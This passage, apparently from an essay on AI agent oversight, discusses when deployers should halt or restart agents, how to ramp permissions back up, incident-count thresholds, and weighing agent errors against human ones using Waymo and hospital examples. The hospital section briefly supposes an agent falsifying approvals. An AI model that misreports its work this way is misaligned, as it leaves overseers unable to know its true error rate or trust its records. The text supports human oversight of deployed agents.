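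Before restarting an agent, the deployer should reproduce the failure with the old version in a safe setting and show that the new version doesn't fail under the same conditions. It should also look for other routes to the same harm. OpenAI closed one route in July, and its agents were back on the internet about three hours after the restart. If nobody can reproduce or explain the failure, the deployer can't know whether it has fixed it, and should restart the agent only with permissions that make a repeat harmless.

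A deployer should restart an agent gradually. Before deploying a trading algorithm, European firms must limit the number and value of its orders and how many exchanges it can use. The owner could let her agent propose debits for a month while a manager makes them, then let it take up to £200, and raise the limit slowly. Someone other than the person who most needs the agent's work should approve each stage.

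She shouldn't set the score back to zero either, because a repair might not work. A simple rule is to leave one incident on the record, so that the agent restarts with a score of 2.303. Another incident within about 1,840 tasks would then require a stop. After about 2,560 tasks without an incident, or six months' work, the score would be back to zero. If an investigation finds that the incident was really a customer's mistake, she should delete it from the record.

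A new version of the underlying model is the hardest case for a small deployer, because it may arrive without notice. It can fix old faults and bring new ones, as Waymo's August release did. The owner should start a new count of incidents, carry over one old incident unless she has evidence that the new version is better on her own tasks, and return to the lower limits for a while. Going back to an earlier version is simpler, because its old record, good and bad, still applies if the tools and instructions are also the same as before.

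### When the human alternative is worse

Stopping an agent can also hurt people. Six vehicles passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January, and the NTSB found that five did not belong to Waymo. If all robotaxis stayed off the road during school runs, some of their passengers would travel with human drivers who also pass school buses.

Before deciding on its recall, Waymo looked at how often human drivers make the same mistake around school buses. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, quoted in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026), was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In a statement to The Robot Report, he said Waymo's rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was one-twelfth that of human drivers. The school district wanted the cars off the road for more than eight hours a day. If Waymo's figures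 are right, that could have led to more pedestrian injuries.

That is a serious argument against a full pause, but a weak one against a narrow restriction. The pedestrian figure comes from Waymo and covers all its driving, so it doesn't establish how the cars behave near school buses. Waymo also had options besides leaving its cars alone or withdrawing them. Leaving them alone should be compared with the best available alternative, which might have been running the same cars with a safety driver or on a different route.

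Suppose a hospital's agent gets two drug orders in 1,000 dangerously wrong, and the tired staff who would replace it get five wrong. Switching it off would add three dangerous errors per 1,000 orders, so the hospital should probably keep it on and have pharmacists check what they can. But an agent may make the same mistake for every patient with a particular allergy, while 20 nurses make more varied errors and may catch one another's. So the hospital should also consider how many patients a single fault could affect before anyone noticed.

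The hospital should also measure the human error rate rather than assume it. A deployer that wants to keep running an agent after a warning should have to produce the comparison, because it has the records. The comparison is useful only if the agent is making honest mistakes and the records are accurate. If the agent has been falsifying approvals, the hospital doesn't know the agent's true error rate and can't make the comparison.

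How much it costs to stop an agent depends largely on the deployer's earlier choices. A firm that dismissed its clerks when it bought the agent will find it very expensive to switch off, and can fairly ask for a few days to make other arrangements. It can't use that excuse for months, because it created the dependence itself. If the owner keeps one clerk who can run Friday's payments by hand, she can stop her agent over a single complaint at little cost.
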